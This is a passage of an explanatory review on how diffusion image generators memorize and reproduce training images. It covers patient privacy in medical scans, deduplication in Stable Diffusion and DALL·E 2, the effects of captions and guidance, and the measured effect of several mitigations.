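Medical datasets often contain only hundreds or thousands of scans, so both theories predict a high risk of copying. Hospitals hope to share synthetic scans in place of real ones, so copies would directly threaten patients' privacy. Removing names is not enough to protect them. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research re-identified patients from the anatomy in their brain scans with 100% accuracy.

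The most extensive measurements come from Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2025. They trained diffusion models on four datasets and generated as many scans as each training set contained. These are the results for the models they built with MONAI, a widely used medical imaging toolkit:

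| Dataset | Training scans | Training scans memorized | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The averages across all the diffusion models tested, including a second design for the three-dimensional scans, were 37.2% and 68.7%. These rates are far above the 0.6% for OpenAI's model on CIFAR-10, even though this test generated only one picture per training image and the CIFAR-10 test generated about 20. The heart dataset may be especially easy to memorize because its 242 items are small regions cut from the scans of 51 patients.

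Part of the difference comes from a looser definition of a copy. Dar and colleagues detected copies with a neural network that also recognises rotated, flipped or slightly altered versions of a scan. Two experts each reviewed 50 of the suspected X-ray copies, and each rejected six. Of the remaining 44, one expert judged 6 to be exact copies and the other judged 13 to be exact. They considered most of the 44 to be copies with small structural differences, such as missing vessels. Those differences don't necessarily protect the patient, but counting only exact copies would give lower rates.

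False alarms account for little of the total. The method wrongly flagged 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays that the models had never trained on, when the team used the same numbers of generated images as in the table.

### Testing the theory on patients' scans

The table's rows differ in anatomy and type of scan as well as dataset size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Dar and colleagues therefore varied the size within a dataset while keeping the number of passes through it fixed. The memorized share fell from 14.3% to 7.4% when they went from 1,000 to 5,000 brain images, and from about 54% to 17.7% when they went from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays. Bonnaire and colleagues also found, using faces, that more data reduced memorization when the number of passes was fixed.

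The number of memorized scans still increased, from 143 to 368 for brain images and from about 2,700 to 3,500 for X-rays. A larger dataset lowers the risk to each patient, but more patients may be affected in total.

Memorization fell further when the number of training steps was held fixed, so that each image in a larger dataset was used fewer times. The share fell to 4.2% for 5,000 brain images and 5.7% for 20,000 X-rays. Those rates are close to the false-alarm rates, so they might include few real copies.

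Memorization kept increasing with training on all four datasets, but the X-ray model's FID stopped improving after about 33,000 of 200,000 steps. Much of the X-ray model's training therefore seems to have added copies without improving the pictures by this measure. On the heart and brain scans, FID fluctuated too much to show when training should have stopped. The smallest networks memorized less than the medium and large ones, except on the heart scans, where even a small network may have had enough capacity to memorize.

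Radiologists rated one GAN's X-rays as close in quality to the diffusion model's, yet the GAN produced no copies, and the few apparent ones were false alarms. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a similar finding by Akbar and colleagues that diffusion models were more likely than StyleGAN to memorize brain scans and chest X-rays, particularly when the dataset was small.

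Transformers can also memorize training images. Dar and colleagues tested one that generates a compressed scan piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. It memorized 49.6% of the heart scans, 58.3% of the knee scans and 40.2% of the brain scans, more than the diffusion models did in each case. The researchers still describe diffusion models as more susceptible overall, partly because the transformer produced poor X-rays and no real copies of the training X-rays. Both types of model learn by reproducing their training examples, while a GAN's generator doesn't, and that may be the important difference.

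Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the scans during training reduced memorization. The share fell from 32.6% to 5.6% for X-rays and from 30.8% to 6.3% for brain scans, but only from 40.5% to 36.0% for heart scans. These changes also made some generated brain scans unrealistic.

In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) added small artificial marks to a few training images to see how diffusion models would handle them. The models either never reproduced a mark or reproduced the whole training image with it, when ideally they would have learned to include the mark in new images. If the same happens with real abnormalities, a synthetic dataset will either leave out a rare condition or show it by copying the scan of a patient who has it.

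## Stable Diffusion before and after deduplication

Removing duplicates from CIFAR-10 reduced the number of extracted images by only 23%, but Nasr and colleagues expected a larger effect on models trained on web data. Comparing the first two versions of Stable Diffusion is a rough way to check this, because its developers trained version 1 on LAION images without removing duplicates, then removed them before training version 2. According to Webster, almost a third of the two billion images in the English-language part of LAION are near-duplicates.

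### How developers find duplicates

The simplest method looks for identical files. A program computes a checksum, a short code that depends on every byte of a file, and drops any image whose code has already come up. This takes one pass through the dataset, and it would catch about 500 million images in the English-language part of LAION. However, it misses resized, compressed or cropped copies, because their bytes differ.

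According to Webster, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a perceptual hash, a short code based on how a picture looks. One common kind shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid and records which cells are brighter than average. Resizing or compressing a picture barely changes this grid, so the copies still match. Cropping shifts everything in the grid, and a new colour on a large object can change many cells, so the hash can miss copies altered in either way.

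Developers can also encode images with a neural network such as CLIP or SSCD and treat two images as duplicates if their encodings are similar enough. This can catch crops and recolourings. A strict similarity threshold leaves many variants in the data, while a loose one removes different pictures that look alike. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since a dataset with hundreds of millions of images has many quadrillions of pairs.

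OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a shortcut the company used to find duplicate images in the training data for its 2022 image generator. OpenAI grouped similar images into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this cuts the number of comparisons about a thousandfold. In a trial on part of the data, it found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters. Clustering a different random sample of the data changes the boundaries between clusters, so OpenAI used five clusterings, which together found 97% of the pairs.

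### OpenAI's results for DALL·E 2

OpenAI began this work because earlier versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes copied training images. The company generated pictures from 50,000 training captions, sorted them by similarity to the original images, and checked the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI gives the example of a clock drawing that appears many times, each showing a different hour.

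Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, because a series of similar clock pictures, for example, might help it learn to draw different times. To check, it trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version. Human raters slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on deduplicated data.

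OpenAI then repeated its search on a model trained with the deduplicated data and found no copies, even after comparing each of the 50,000 generated pictures with the entire training set. By the rule of three, this puts the copying rate below about 0.006% per attempt, at least for captions like these. The test could still have missed captions that produce a copy only once in many attempts. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI has not released the model or its training data.

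### Webster's comparison of six models

Stable Diffusion's weights and much of its training data are public, so Webster could test both versions as an outside researcher. A memorized caption often produces a sharp picture after a single denoising step, while other captions produce only a blur. Webster's attack used this difference to rank the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images, and then compared the pictures from the highest-ranked captions with the training data.

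| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies of the caption's own image | Exact copies of another training image | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

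Exact copies of the caption's own image fell by at least 94% from version 1 to version 2, while template copies fell by only 53%. The first figure is a minimum because Webster reports no exact copies for version 2 in the text but four in the table.

The template counts are less reliable. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) used Webster's published list for their own tests and found that many entries showed the same template with a different pattern. They removed these repeats, along with captions that didn't reproduce the image listed with them, and kept 70 exact copies and only 24 template copies. Webster's method also missed some copies, such as those with a slightly different crop.

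The choice of captions favours the newer models. The roughly 100 captions that Webster tried by hand on Midjourney came from Stable Diffusion 1, as did those for DeepFloyd IF, and the shortlist for version 2 seems to have come from there too. The low counts therefore mainly show that most of version 1's copies disappeared.

Deduplication may not be the only reason they disappeared. Version 2 uses a different text encoder, and Kim and No found that version 1's encoder contributes to memorization. OpenAI's test is better evidence that duplicates matter, because the company changed little else.

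### Models built on version 1

OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that their developers fine-tuned, or trained further, on other pictures. Each still produced at least as many exact copies of the images paired with the captions as Stable Diffusion 1 did. Webster concluded that fine-tuning had made the copying worse in Realistic Vision.

A later test, in *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), confirms the inheritance but not the increase. It compares a model's outputs for suspect captions with its outputs for 300 control captions, and counts an image as memorized only if the resemblance is too strong to be chance. Of 61 suspect images, 36 counted as memorized for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 35 for version 1.5, which continues 1.4's training. Thirty counted as memorized for a later release of Realistic Vision, including 29 of the 36 from version 1.4. A developer who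 starts from an old model can therefore inherit its memorized images even if the new training data contains no duplicates.

### Why template copies survive

Many template copies come from online shops. Webster's examples include pictures from a flooring company that show the same furnished room with different carpets. Suppose a catalogue contains 200 such pictures. No two are identical, so a strict deduplication tool may keep them all. In every pass through the data, the model then trains on the room 200 times and on each carpet once, so it can memorize the room and still vary the carpet.

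Webster's duplicate counts fit this explanation. The images behind template copies had relatively few duplicates as whole pictures, but probably many if the part that varied is ignored. López Amado and colleagues also found signs of this inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. They repeatedly applied the model's denoiser to a training image at a fixed noise level to see which parts remained. In one template image, the room persisted while the pattern on the curtains faded.

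Defining duplicates more loosely should remove more templates. OpenAI's clock drawings are templates in this sense, and its method caught them, which may be why the company found no copies afterwards. Removing more images might do little harm to the model. Webster cites earlier research that removed about half of a 400-million-image LAION dataset because of similar content, without harming a CLIP model trained on the rest. Comparing images doesn't remove repeated captions, though, which also encourage copying.

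The fall in exact copies probably matters more for privacy than the surviving templates. Most of the images Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were photographs of people, whereas template copies are commonly pictures of products.

### A benchmark with the opposite ranking

In *MMDT*, a benchmark of several kinds of risk, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that Stable Diffusion 2 memorizes more than version 1.5. They chose 994 LAION images whose captions mention people or daily life, had each model generate pictures from those captions, and measured the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the generated and original pictures.

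| Model | Average similarity to the training image |
|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 0.7765 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.7536 |
| SDXL | 0.7521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.7411 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.7098 |
| FLUX | 0.6943 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.6752 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.6335 |

Xu and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion 2 has the highest memorization of the models they tested, but Amazon's Nova Canvas has a higher score in their table.

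The two studies disagree because they measure different things. Webster looked for pictures that match a training image almost pixel for pixel. CLIP scores how similar the content is, so two separate photographs of the same politician at a podium can score highly even if the pose and background differ. Xu and colleagues found that models could reproduce particular celebrities, well-known paintings and the Getty Images watermark, but saw no clear copying at the pixel level.

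A change in exact copying could hardly affect the benchmark's average. Nasr and colleagues extracted only 0.03% of the most duplicated images from Stable Diffusion, a rate that implies less than one expected copy among 994 captions. Version 2's average is 0.0125 higher than version 1.5's. Each new perfect copy would raise the average by only about 0.00026, so version 2 would need about 48 of them to produce that gap through copying alone. The gap must come mostly from pictures that resemble the originals without copying them. Version 2 could therefore make far fewer copies than version 1 and still have a higher average.

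It is doubtful that this average measures memorization at all. A model that follows captions more closely will usually score higher, even on images that were never in its training data, and Xu and colleagues included no such images as a baseline. They attribute the higher scores of the later Stable Diffusion models to better image generation, and DALL·E 3's low score partly to its artistic style. They also kept the best of three pictures per caption for open-weight models but generated only one for the DALL·E models. Nova Canvas has the top score, but Amazon has not published its training data, so the model may not have trained on these images.

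The benchmark does highlight a risk that deduplication doesn't remove. A celebrity appears in thousands of different photographs, and a model can learn the face from them even if no photograph occurs twice. An average over 994 captions can't show whether this also happens to private individuals with only a handful of pictures online.

### How many copies it takes

López Amado and colleagues tested how memorization depends on the number of copies, which neither version of Stable Diffusion shows, by adding repeated images to CIFAR-10. They split 64 images into eight groups of eight and included the images in each group 2, 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 times. They then trained a diffusion model on this dataset and compared it with a public model of the same design trained on the same images without the added repeats.

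Of 50,000 pictures from the model with repeats, 16,605 (about a third) were copies of the planted images, which made up only a fifth of its training examples. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two models came from separate training runs and the one with repeats had a slightly higher error on unseen images. That difference is unlikely to explain so much copying.

The researchers also measured how strongly the model had memorized each image. They applied the denoiser to the image repeatedly at a fixed noise level and recorded the highest level at which the result stayed close to the original, which they call the critical scale. For images that appeared once, the median was 0.142, almost the same as the 0.137 for images outside the training set. For images with eight or more copies, it was between 1.04 and 1.43. In the public model, the same images scored between 0.12 and 0.27.

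Most of the increase happened between one copy and eight. Going from 8 copies to 800 raised the critical scale by only 38%. For a model that had stored its training set perfectly, the researchers derived an approximate formula:

critical scale ≈ d / √(2 ln(N / m))

Here d is the distance to the nearest other training image, N is the number of training examples and m is the number of copies. For this dataset, the formula predicts an increase of 11% from 1 copy to 8, and 43% from 8 to 800. The second prediction is close to the measured 38%, but the first is far below the measured sevenfold rise. This is probably because the trained model had not stored images that had only one copy. A few more copies were enough for it to store an image, and further copies made little difference to how strongly the image was stored.

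A second experiment tested how many copies of a planted image it takes for the image to start appearing in the output. The team trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added different planted images to each, with 1 to 32 copies of each one. This design is cleaner because each model serves as the control for the other's planted images. The team generated 100,000 images per model. Planted images with four copies or fewer almost never appeared among them. Those with eight copies appeared between about 1 and 14 times on average, depending on the kind of image, and every one with 16 or more copies appeared at least once.

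Eight copies is not a safe limit for other models. These models went through their data about 167 times, so they trained on an image with eight copies roughly 1,300 times. A web-scale model makes far fewer passes over its data. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on each picture about nine times, as the smaller estimate of its dataset implies, it trained on an image with 100 copies about 900 times. Most of the images Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, so the two results are roughly consistent. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the models differ greatly in size and only Stable Diffusion uses captions.

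### Typical and unusual images

Removing every duplicate would not stop memorization entirely. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* tested this by training a diffusion model on 20,000 unique artificial strings of symbols. The strings were generated by fixed rules, some applied more often than others, so some short sequences were common and others rare. As training continued, the model began to output exact copies of its training strings, starting with those made from common sequences.

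The researchers found the same pattern with 10,000 celebrity photographs. They used labels for 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how typical each face was. The model copied typical faces earlier in training than unusual ones. With the strings, the model also began to reproduce common parts before it copied any whole string. Template copies may arise similarly, since in both cases a part recurs many times but no complete example does.

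This seems to conflict with the result for Imagen, from which Nasr and colleagues extracted three of the 500 most unusual images they tried. The second experiment by López Amado and colleagues suggests that both results can be true, because a model can store an unusual image from one copy and still hardly ever generate it. Some of the pictures they added looked unlike the rest of the data, such as coloured handwritten digits among photographs of animals and vehicles. The critical scale flagged 8 of the 12 digit images that had only one copy, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of comparable images. Yet digits with so few copies almost never appeared in the output.

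An unusual image is easy to store because no similar images compete with it. But it makes up a tiny share of the training data, so a model that generates pictures at random will rarely produce it. The right caption can make the model produce it. In the theory that López Amado and colleagues develop, a caption can raise the weight of one training image just as extra copies would. Nasr and colleagues gave Imagen each image's own caption, whereas the experiments with strings and faces recorded which training examples appeared in the output first, a test that favors typical examples.

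The Imagen test can't confirm this explanation, because Nasr and colleagues tried no typical images without duplicates for comparison.

### What is known about newer models

The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 deduplicated its training images with a more flexible method than the perceptual hash used for version 2. They sorted the images into 16,000 clusters and used SSCD to compare those within each cluster (*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2024). The resulting model seems to copy less, though the evidence is thin. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) tested it on 500 captions that earlier Stable Diffusion models had memorized, and 39 produced an SSCD similarity above 0.3. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports 32 from the same kind of test.

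Many of the 32 or 39 pictures may only resemble the originals rather than copy them, because a similarity of 0.3 is well below the usual thresholds for template and exact copies. The captions also come from older models, so they would miss anything that only Stable Diffusion 3 has memorized. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* leaves a systematic study of models with this newer design to future work. Both tests used Stable Diffusion 3, and their results may not carry over to version 3.5.

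Researchers have mostly created the memorization they study in SDXL, a larger successor to version 2. In *Steering Away from Memorization*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) found few verified examples of copying to work with, so they fine-tuned SDXL on 51 image-caption pairs from Webster's list. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly repeated chosen images while training small add-ons for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, because ordinary training of such add-ons produces relatively little memorization. These experiments show that SDXL can memorize repeated images, but they don't measure how many images the released model had already memorized.

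The evidence on FLUX is weaker still. Its similarity score of 0.6943 in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues is lower than that of any Stable Diffusion model in the table. But the same score was higher for version 2 than for version 1.5, and it can't reveal a small number of exact copies. A fair test would need captions chosen for FLUX, and selecting them as Webster did would require a list of its most duplicated training images.

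## One image model under different captions and guidance settings

Deduplication changes which pictures a model learns from, but leakage can also vary when only the captions change, or when the weights stay the same and only the generation settings change. In one test described below, the same model, caption and random start produced either a memorized picture or a new one, depending only on the step at which guidance began.

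### The guidance formula

Most text-to-image diffusion models use a technique called classifier-free guidance, which combines the model's noise predictions with and without the caption:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

Here s is the guidance scale. The formula applies to each of the thousands of numbers in a prediction. Suppose one of these numbers is 0.20 without the caption and 0.30 with it, a difference of 0.10.

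| Guidance scale | Calculation | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 + 1 × 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 | 0.90 |

At scale 0, the program ignores the caption. At scale 1, it uses the model's prediction with the caption, without changing that prediction. At scale 7, it goes far beyond anything the model predicted. Higher scales usually make pictures match their captions better but reduce variety. Researchers often test Stable Diffusion at 7 or 7.5.

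### Repeated pictures and repeated captions

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, tested how much of the copying comes from repeated pictures and how much from repeated captions. They first searched a subset of 8 million LAION images for existing duplicates and found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each group. The model reproduced some of the pictures, but only from groups whose captions were also alike.

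In a controlled experiment, they then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images for about 160 passes and generated 4,000 pictures from the training captions. They measured each picture's SSCD similarity to its nearest training image and used the 95th percentile as their copying score.

In the versions with repeats, some images appeared five times as often as the others. The repeats either kept the image's original caption or had different captions, which the team generated with BLIP, a model that describes images.

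| Training data | Copying score |
|---|---|
| No repeats | 0.638 |
| Repeated images with varied captions | 0.576 |
| Repeated images with repeated captions | 0.663 |

Repeating images with varied captions reduced copying, and more repeats reduced it further. When the captions were repeated too, more repeats generally increased copying.

The first two rows differ in captions as well as repeats, because images without repeats kept a single caption, so they don't show that repetition protects an image. In another test, the team gave every image 20 extra captions, and the score was 0.420 without repeats and 0.470 with them. Repetition therefore still increased copying slightly when captions were equally varied. The extra captions had a much larger effect, lowering the score by about 0.2 in both cases.

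Somepalli and colleagues also tried other changes to the captions, some during training and some only when generating pictures. These are the scores for the data with repeated images and captions:

| Change to the caption | Made during training | Made at generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Choose among 20 extra captions | 0.470 | Not tested |
| Sometimes replace the caption with random words | 0.580 | Not tested |
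| Add noise to the encoded caption | 0.598 | 0.639 |
| Repeat one of its words | 0.644 | 0.602 |
| Add or swap in random words | 0.669 | 0.555 |
| Add random numbers | Not tested | 0.568 |

Adding or swapping in random words didn't help during training but worked best at generation, probably because it changed the exact caption the model had learned to connect with a picture. For a developer who can retrain the model, extra captions help most. The developer can also keep near-duplicates in the data and vary only their captions, which Somepalli and colleagues recommend when it is unclear whether two images count as duplicates.

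### Specific captions

The same team varied how specific the captions were, using photographs from ten categories. The first model's captions all read "An image", the second's gave the category name, the third's were BLIP descriptions of each picture, and the fourth's were six random tokens per picture. Copying was lowest with the fixed caption and highest with the descriptions. The random captions were just as distinctive as the descriptions but led to less copying, so a caption that also fits the picture seems to increase copying.

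The model copies more when each picture has its own caption than when pictures share one, because each caption is then linked to a single picture. Giving one picture many captions reduces copying, because the model trains on each pairing less often and so links no caption to the picture as strongly.

Specific captions also have benefits. The model with BLIP descriptions had the best FID, 17.7, while the others scored 39.8 or worse. Part of that advantage may come from the copying, because FID compares the output with the training images, and a model that reproduces them gets a better score.

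Other kinds of conditioning, such as the encoded faces that some face generators use, may have a similar effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *SIDE* that any label that divides the training data into groups increases memorization, but they also extracted images from models trained without labels.

### How guidance pulls a picture towards a stored one

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, followed the copying process step by step. At the first step, the picture is pure noise and contains no clue to what it should become. Without a caption, the model's best guess at the finished picture is roughly the average of all its training images. With a memorized caption, its guess can already be close to the stored image. Guidance then exaggerates whatever distinguishes the stored image from the average:

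guided guess ≈ average + s × (stored image − average)

Suppose a point has a brightness of 0.5 in the average image and 0.6 in the stored image, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a guidance scale of 7, the guided guess is 0.5 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is brighter than white.

The program mixes this exaggerated guess into the picture it passes to the next step. Both of the next predictions start from that picture, so even the one made without the caption now contains traces of the stored image. Over the following steps, the prediction without the caption can come to match the one with it. Once both predict 0.6, guidance has no difference to multiply, so the result is 0.6 at any scale and the final picture is a copy rather than an exaggeration.

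The team's proofs assume a model that makes the best possible predictions, but measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit them. The researchers generated 20 pictures at guidance scale 7.5 for each of 446 captions from Webster's list. For 135 captions, at least one picture was a copy. With these captions, the model's guess was closer to the training image at the first step than with the other 311, and it moved much closer over the next few steps. With the other 311, the guess typically moved away.

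These measurements used a single guidance scale, so they don't show what happens when guidance changes. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by switching guidance on at different steps. Its noise levels run from about 1,000 down to 0 in steps of 20. For one caption about a radio show, starting guidance at level 779 or earlier always gave the same memorized picture. Starting it one step later, at 759, gave a new picture.

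Jain and colleagues describe the early part of the process as an attraction basin, a region from which guidance leads to the stored image. When the process leaves this region depends on the model, the caption and the random start. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it left at about level 800 for one caption and 650 for another. In a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that the team fine-tuned on 10,000 images, it left near level 500 for every caption.

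If guidance starts too late, the picture hardly follows the caption. The researchers therefore tracked how much the caption changes the program's prediction, which drops sharply as the process leaves the region, and switched guidance on after the first drop. This takes no extra computation, since the program already makes predictions with and without the caption. They also tried steering away from the caption at first, so that the drop comes sooner and leaves more steps for normal guidance.

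### Copying at higher guidance scales

*An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) gives some support to the idea that a higher guidance scale always produces more copying, as one might expect if guidance exaggerates a stored image. The paper tested scales from 0 to 7 in steps of 1. Some pictures only resembled a training image at low scales and became copies at higher ones. Others were already copies at relatively low scales, so training images differ in how much guidance it takes to reproduce them.

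Generators of 3D shapes behave differently. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a text-guided diffusion model with 323 million weights on 50,000 objects, then generated shapes from training captions at guidance scales of 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. They measured whether the generated shapes were closer to the training set than real shapes the model had not trained on. Memorization was low at 0 and 1, highest at 3, and lower above 3. A model with 1.5 billion weights and a model that used category labels instead of captions showed the same pattern.

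The team illustrates this with the caption "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base". A smaller distance means a closer match.

| Guidance scale | Nearest training shape | Distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A toy gun | 5,748 |
| 1 | A vase | 3,482 |
| 3 | The lamp with this caption | 1,076 |
| 5 | A thin cylinder on a round base | 4,202 |
| 7 | A thin cylinder on a round base | 4,134 |
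| 10 | A different table lamp | 2,610 |

Pu and colleagues suggest that strong guidance makes the model overemphasise part of the caption, such as the base or the shade, so it no longer produces the complete training shape. They based this on a few examples and did not test it separately.

The peak at a guidance scale of 3 may be specific to this kind of model. Stable Diffusion still produces many copies at 7 and 7.5. The researchers also trained an image generator of the same design on pictures of the same objects. It memorized more than the shape generator did, but they didn't vary its guidance scale. They acknowledge that the measure of distance between shapes is imperfect.

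Both studies suggest that some guidance leads to more copying than none, but the results for shapes show that copying doesn't always increase with the scale. A developer who lowers the scale from 7 to 3 therefore can't assume that leakage will fall, and would need to test the model at both settings. Switching guidance off isn't a good alternative, because the shape generator's quality was poor at scales 0 and 1.

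Captions had a more consistent effect in the same model. Memorization increased as Pu and colleagues changed the captions from short phrases to sentences and then to paragraphs, much as specific captions increased copying in images.

### The text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder pads short captions with copies of the end-of-text marker, and Kim and No found that these copies contribute to memorization. All the memorized captions they examined had fewer than 40 tokens, so each was padded with more than 30 copies. Blanking out only the original marker hardly changed the image, which had an SSCD similarity of 0.95 to the unmodified output. Blanking out the copies reduced the similarity to 0.07.

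Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder fills the empty positions with a neutral token instead. Kim and No argue that this change, not deduplication, is the main reason version 2.1 makes so few exact copies.

Their experiments don't establish this. Blanking out the padding in version 1.4 removes a cue that the model had during training, but a model trained with neutral padding might have learned to find the same stored images through another cue. Separating the two explanations would require training a model on the deduplicated data with the old padding, or on the original data with the new padding. OpenAI's experiment with DALL·E 2 also suggests that deduplication can remove copies when little else changes, so both changes probably contributed.

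The repeated end marker also can't explain every kind of copying. Zhao and colleagues measured attention, the weight the image model gives to each position in the encoded caption. For an exact copy in version 1.4, the end marker received unusually high attention, but so did several other positions. For template copies in version 2.0, the end marker received no more attention than with ordinary captions, and less in the early steps.

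### Strengthening the caption's own words

Many attempts to prevent copying weaken the caption's influence. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes strengthening the caption's words while reducing other signals. In the first 5 of 50 steps, the method spreads attention from each position to its neighbours, so no single word dominates. Throughout generation, it doubles the weight of the caption's words and cuts that of the padding to a tenth.

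Doubling the weight given to the caption made the images match it better and left their similarity to the training image about the same. In one example, the caption asked for a blue guitar, and the model drew a brown one before the change and a blue one after it.

Weakening the padding probably accounts for most of the reduction in copying, since strengthening the words alone had little overall effect on similarity. This fits Kim and No's findings. On 340 memorized captions, changing the weights without spreading attention lowered the average SSCD similarity from 0.547 to 0.205. Also spreading attention gave a similarity of 0.209 and a better match to the caption.

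Joo and colleagues also tested whether their method works only because it weakens guidance. They used a variant of the method at scale 7 to change either the size or the direction of the difference between the two predictions, one at a time.

| What changed in the guidance | Similarity to the training image |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Size only | 0.499 |
| Direction only | 0.343 |
| Both | 0.346 |

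Almost all of the reduction came from the change in direction, so a program can reduce copying considerably while keeping guidance as strong as before. The size test covers only the change in strength that this variant made, so it doesn't show what a much lower guidance scale would do.

### Comparing the fixes

Kim and No compared several methods on 458 captions that reliably produce exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured SSCD similarity to the unmodified model's image, so a lower score means less copying. The other two scores are automatic ratings, where higher is better.

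| Change at generation | Similarity | Match with caption | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral padding, end marker blanked out | 0.08 | 0.31 | 5.09 |
| Attention moved from the end marker and padding to the start marker | 0.09 | 0.30 | 5.18 |
| 70% of the padding blanked out | 0.10 | 0.31 | 5.13 |
| Neutral padding only | 0.14 | 0.32 | 5.21 |
| Encoded caption adjusted to reduce its effect | 0.51 | 0.32 | 5.22 |
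| Random numbers added to the caption | 0.53 | 0.31 | 5.20 |
| Random words added to the caption | 0.58 | 0.31 | 5.23 |

Neutral padding alone prevents most of the copying with little measurable loss of quality. It also didn't change how well images matched their captions in a test of 1,500 ordinary captions, so a developer could use it for every request. The bottom three methods have averages near 0.5 and vary widely between random starts, which suggests that they prevent copying on only some attempts. The quality scores may miss some damage, because Kim and No saw distorted pictures from the second method even though its scores are close to the rest.

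The captions all lead to exact copies in version 1.4, which favours methods that target the padding. Joo and colleagues used 500 captions, most of which lead to template copies, and found a clearer loss of quality. Their method lowered similarity to the training image from 0.544 to 0.227, but also lowered the match with the caption from 0.301 to 0.273. Choosing a different random start for each picture gave the same similarity and a slightly worse match, 0.265. The similarity scores in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Joo and colleagues compared pictures with the training images themselves.

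Their method also worked on DeepFloyd IF, which has a different text encoder. It reduced template copies from 56 to 29 of 144 pictures, but the predicted human preference score also fell sharply, from 0.40 to 0.11.

Some methods steer away from the memorized picture directly. Zhao and colleagues add a term to the guidance formula:

guided prediction = N + s × (A − N) − r × (C − N)

N is the prediction without a caption, C is the prediction with the original caption, and A is the prediction after the program reduces attention at the positions where it is abnormally high. The number r sets how strongly the program pushes away from the original prediction. Pushing away without a good alternative can ruin the picture, so the formula also includes A. Zhao and colleagues report that this method was the most consistent of those they compared across exact and template copies.

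*Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also steers image generation away from the original caption, but towards a reworded one. When the caption has an unusually large effect at the first step, GPT-4 suggests up to 25 alternatives. For example, it changed "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast" to "The Empowered Business Woman's Podcast". Each suggestion took about 0.9 seconds and cost about $0.02.

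A detector of this kind leaves most ordinary requests unchanged, but any memorized caption it misses can still produce a copy. Joo and colleagues measured this trade-off with a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary captions. Average similarity on memorized captions fell from 0.549 to 0.348 when they changed only the flagged requests, and to 0.208 when they changed every request. Average picture quality on ordinary captions hardly changed with the detector.

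### Who controls the settings

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix the guidance scale, delay guidance or replace the padding, and its users can't undo these changes, though they may still control the caption. Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 captions written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1, and about 1.2% of the pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. Some were false matches, often with simple textures, but the team searched only about 40% of the training data and probably missed other copies. Users can therefore get partial copies without trying to, sometimes from captions that don't mention what the training image shows.

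Somepalli and colleagues suggest that a service could offer users a switch to generate a new picture with an altered caption. This could help users avoid copies, but someone trying to extract training images would leave it off.

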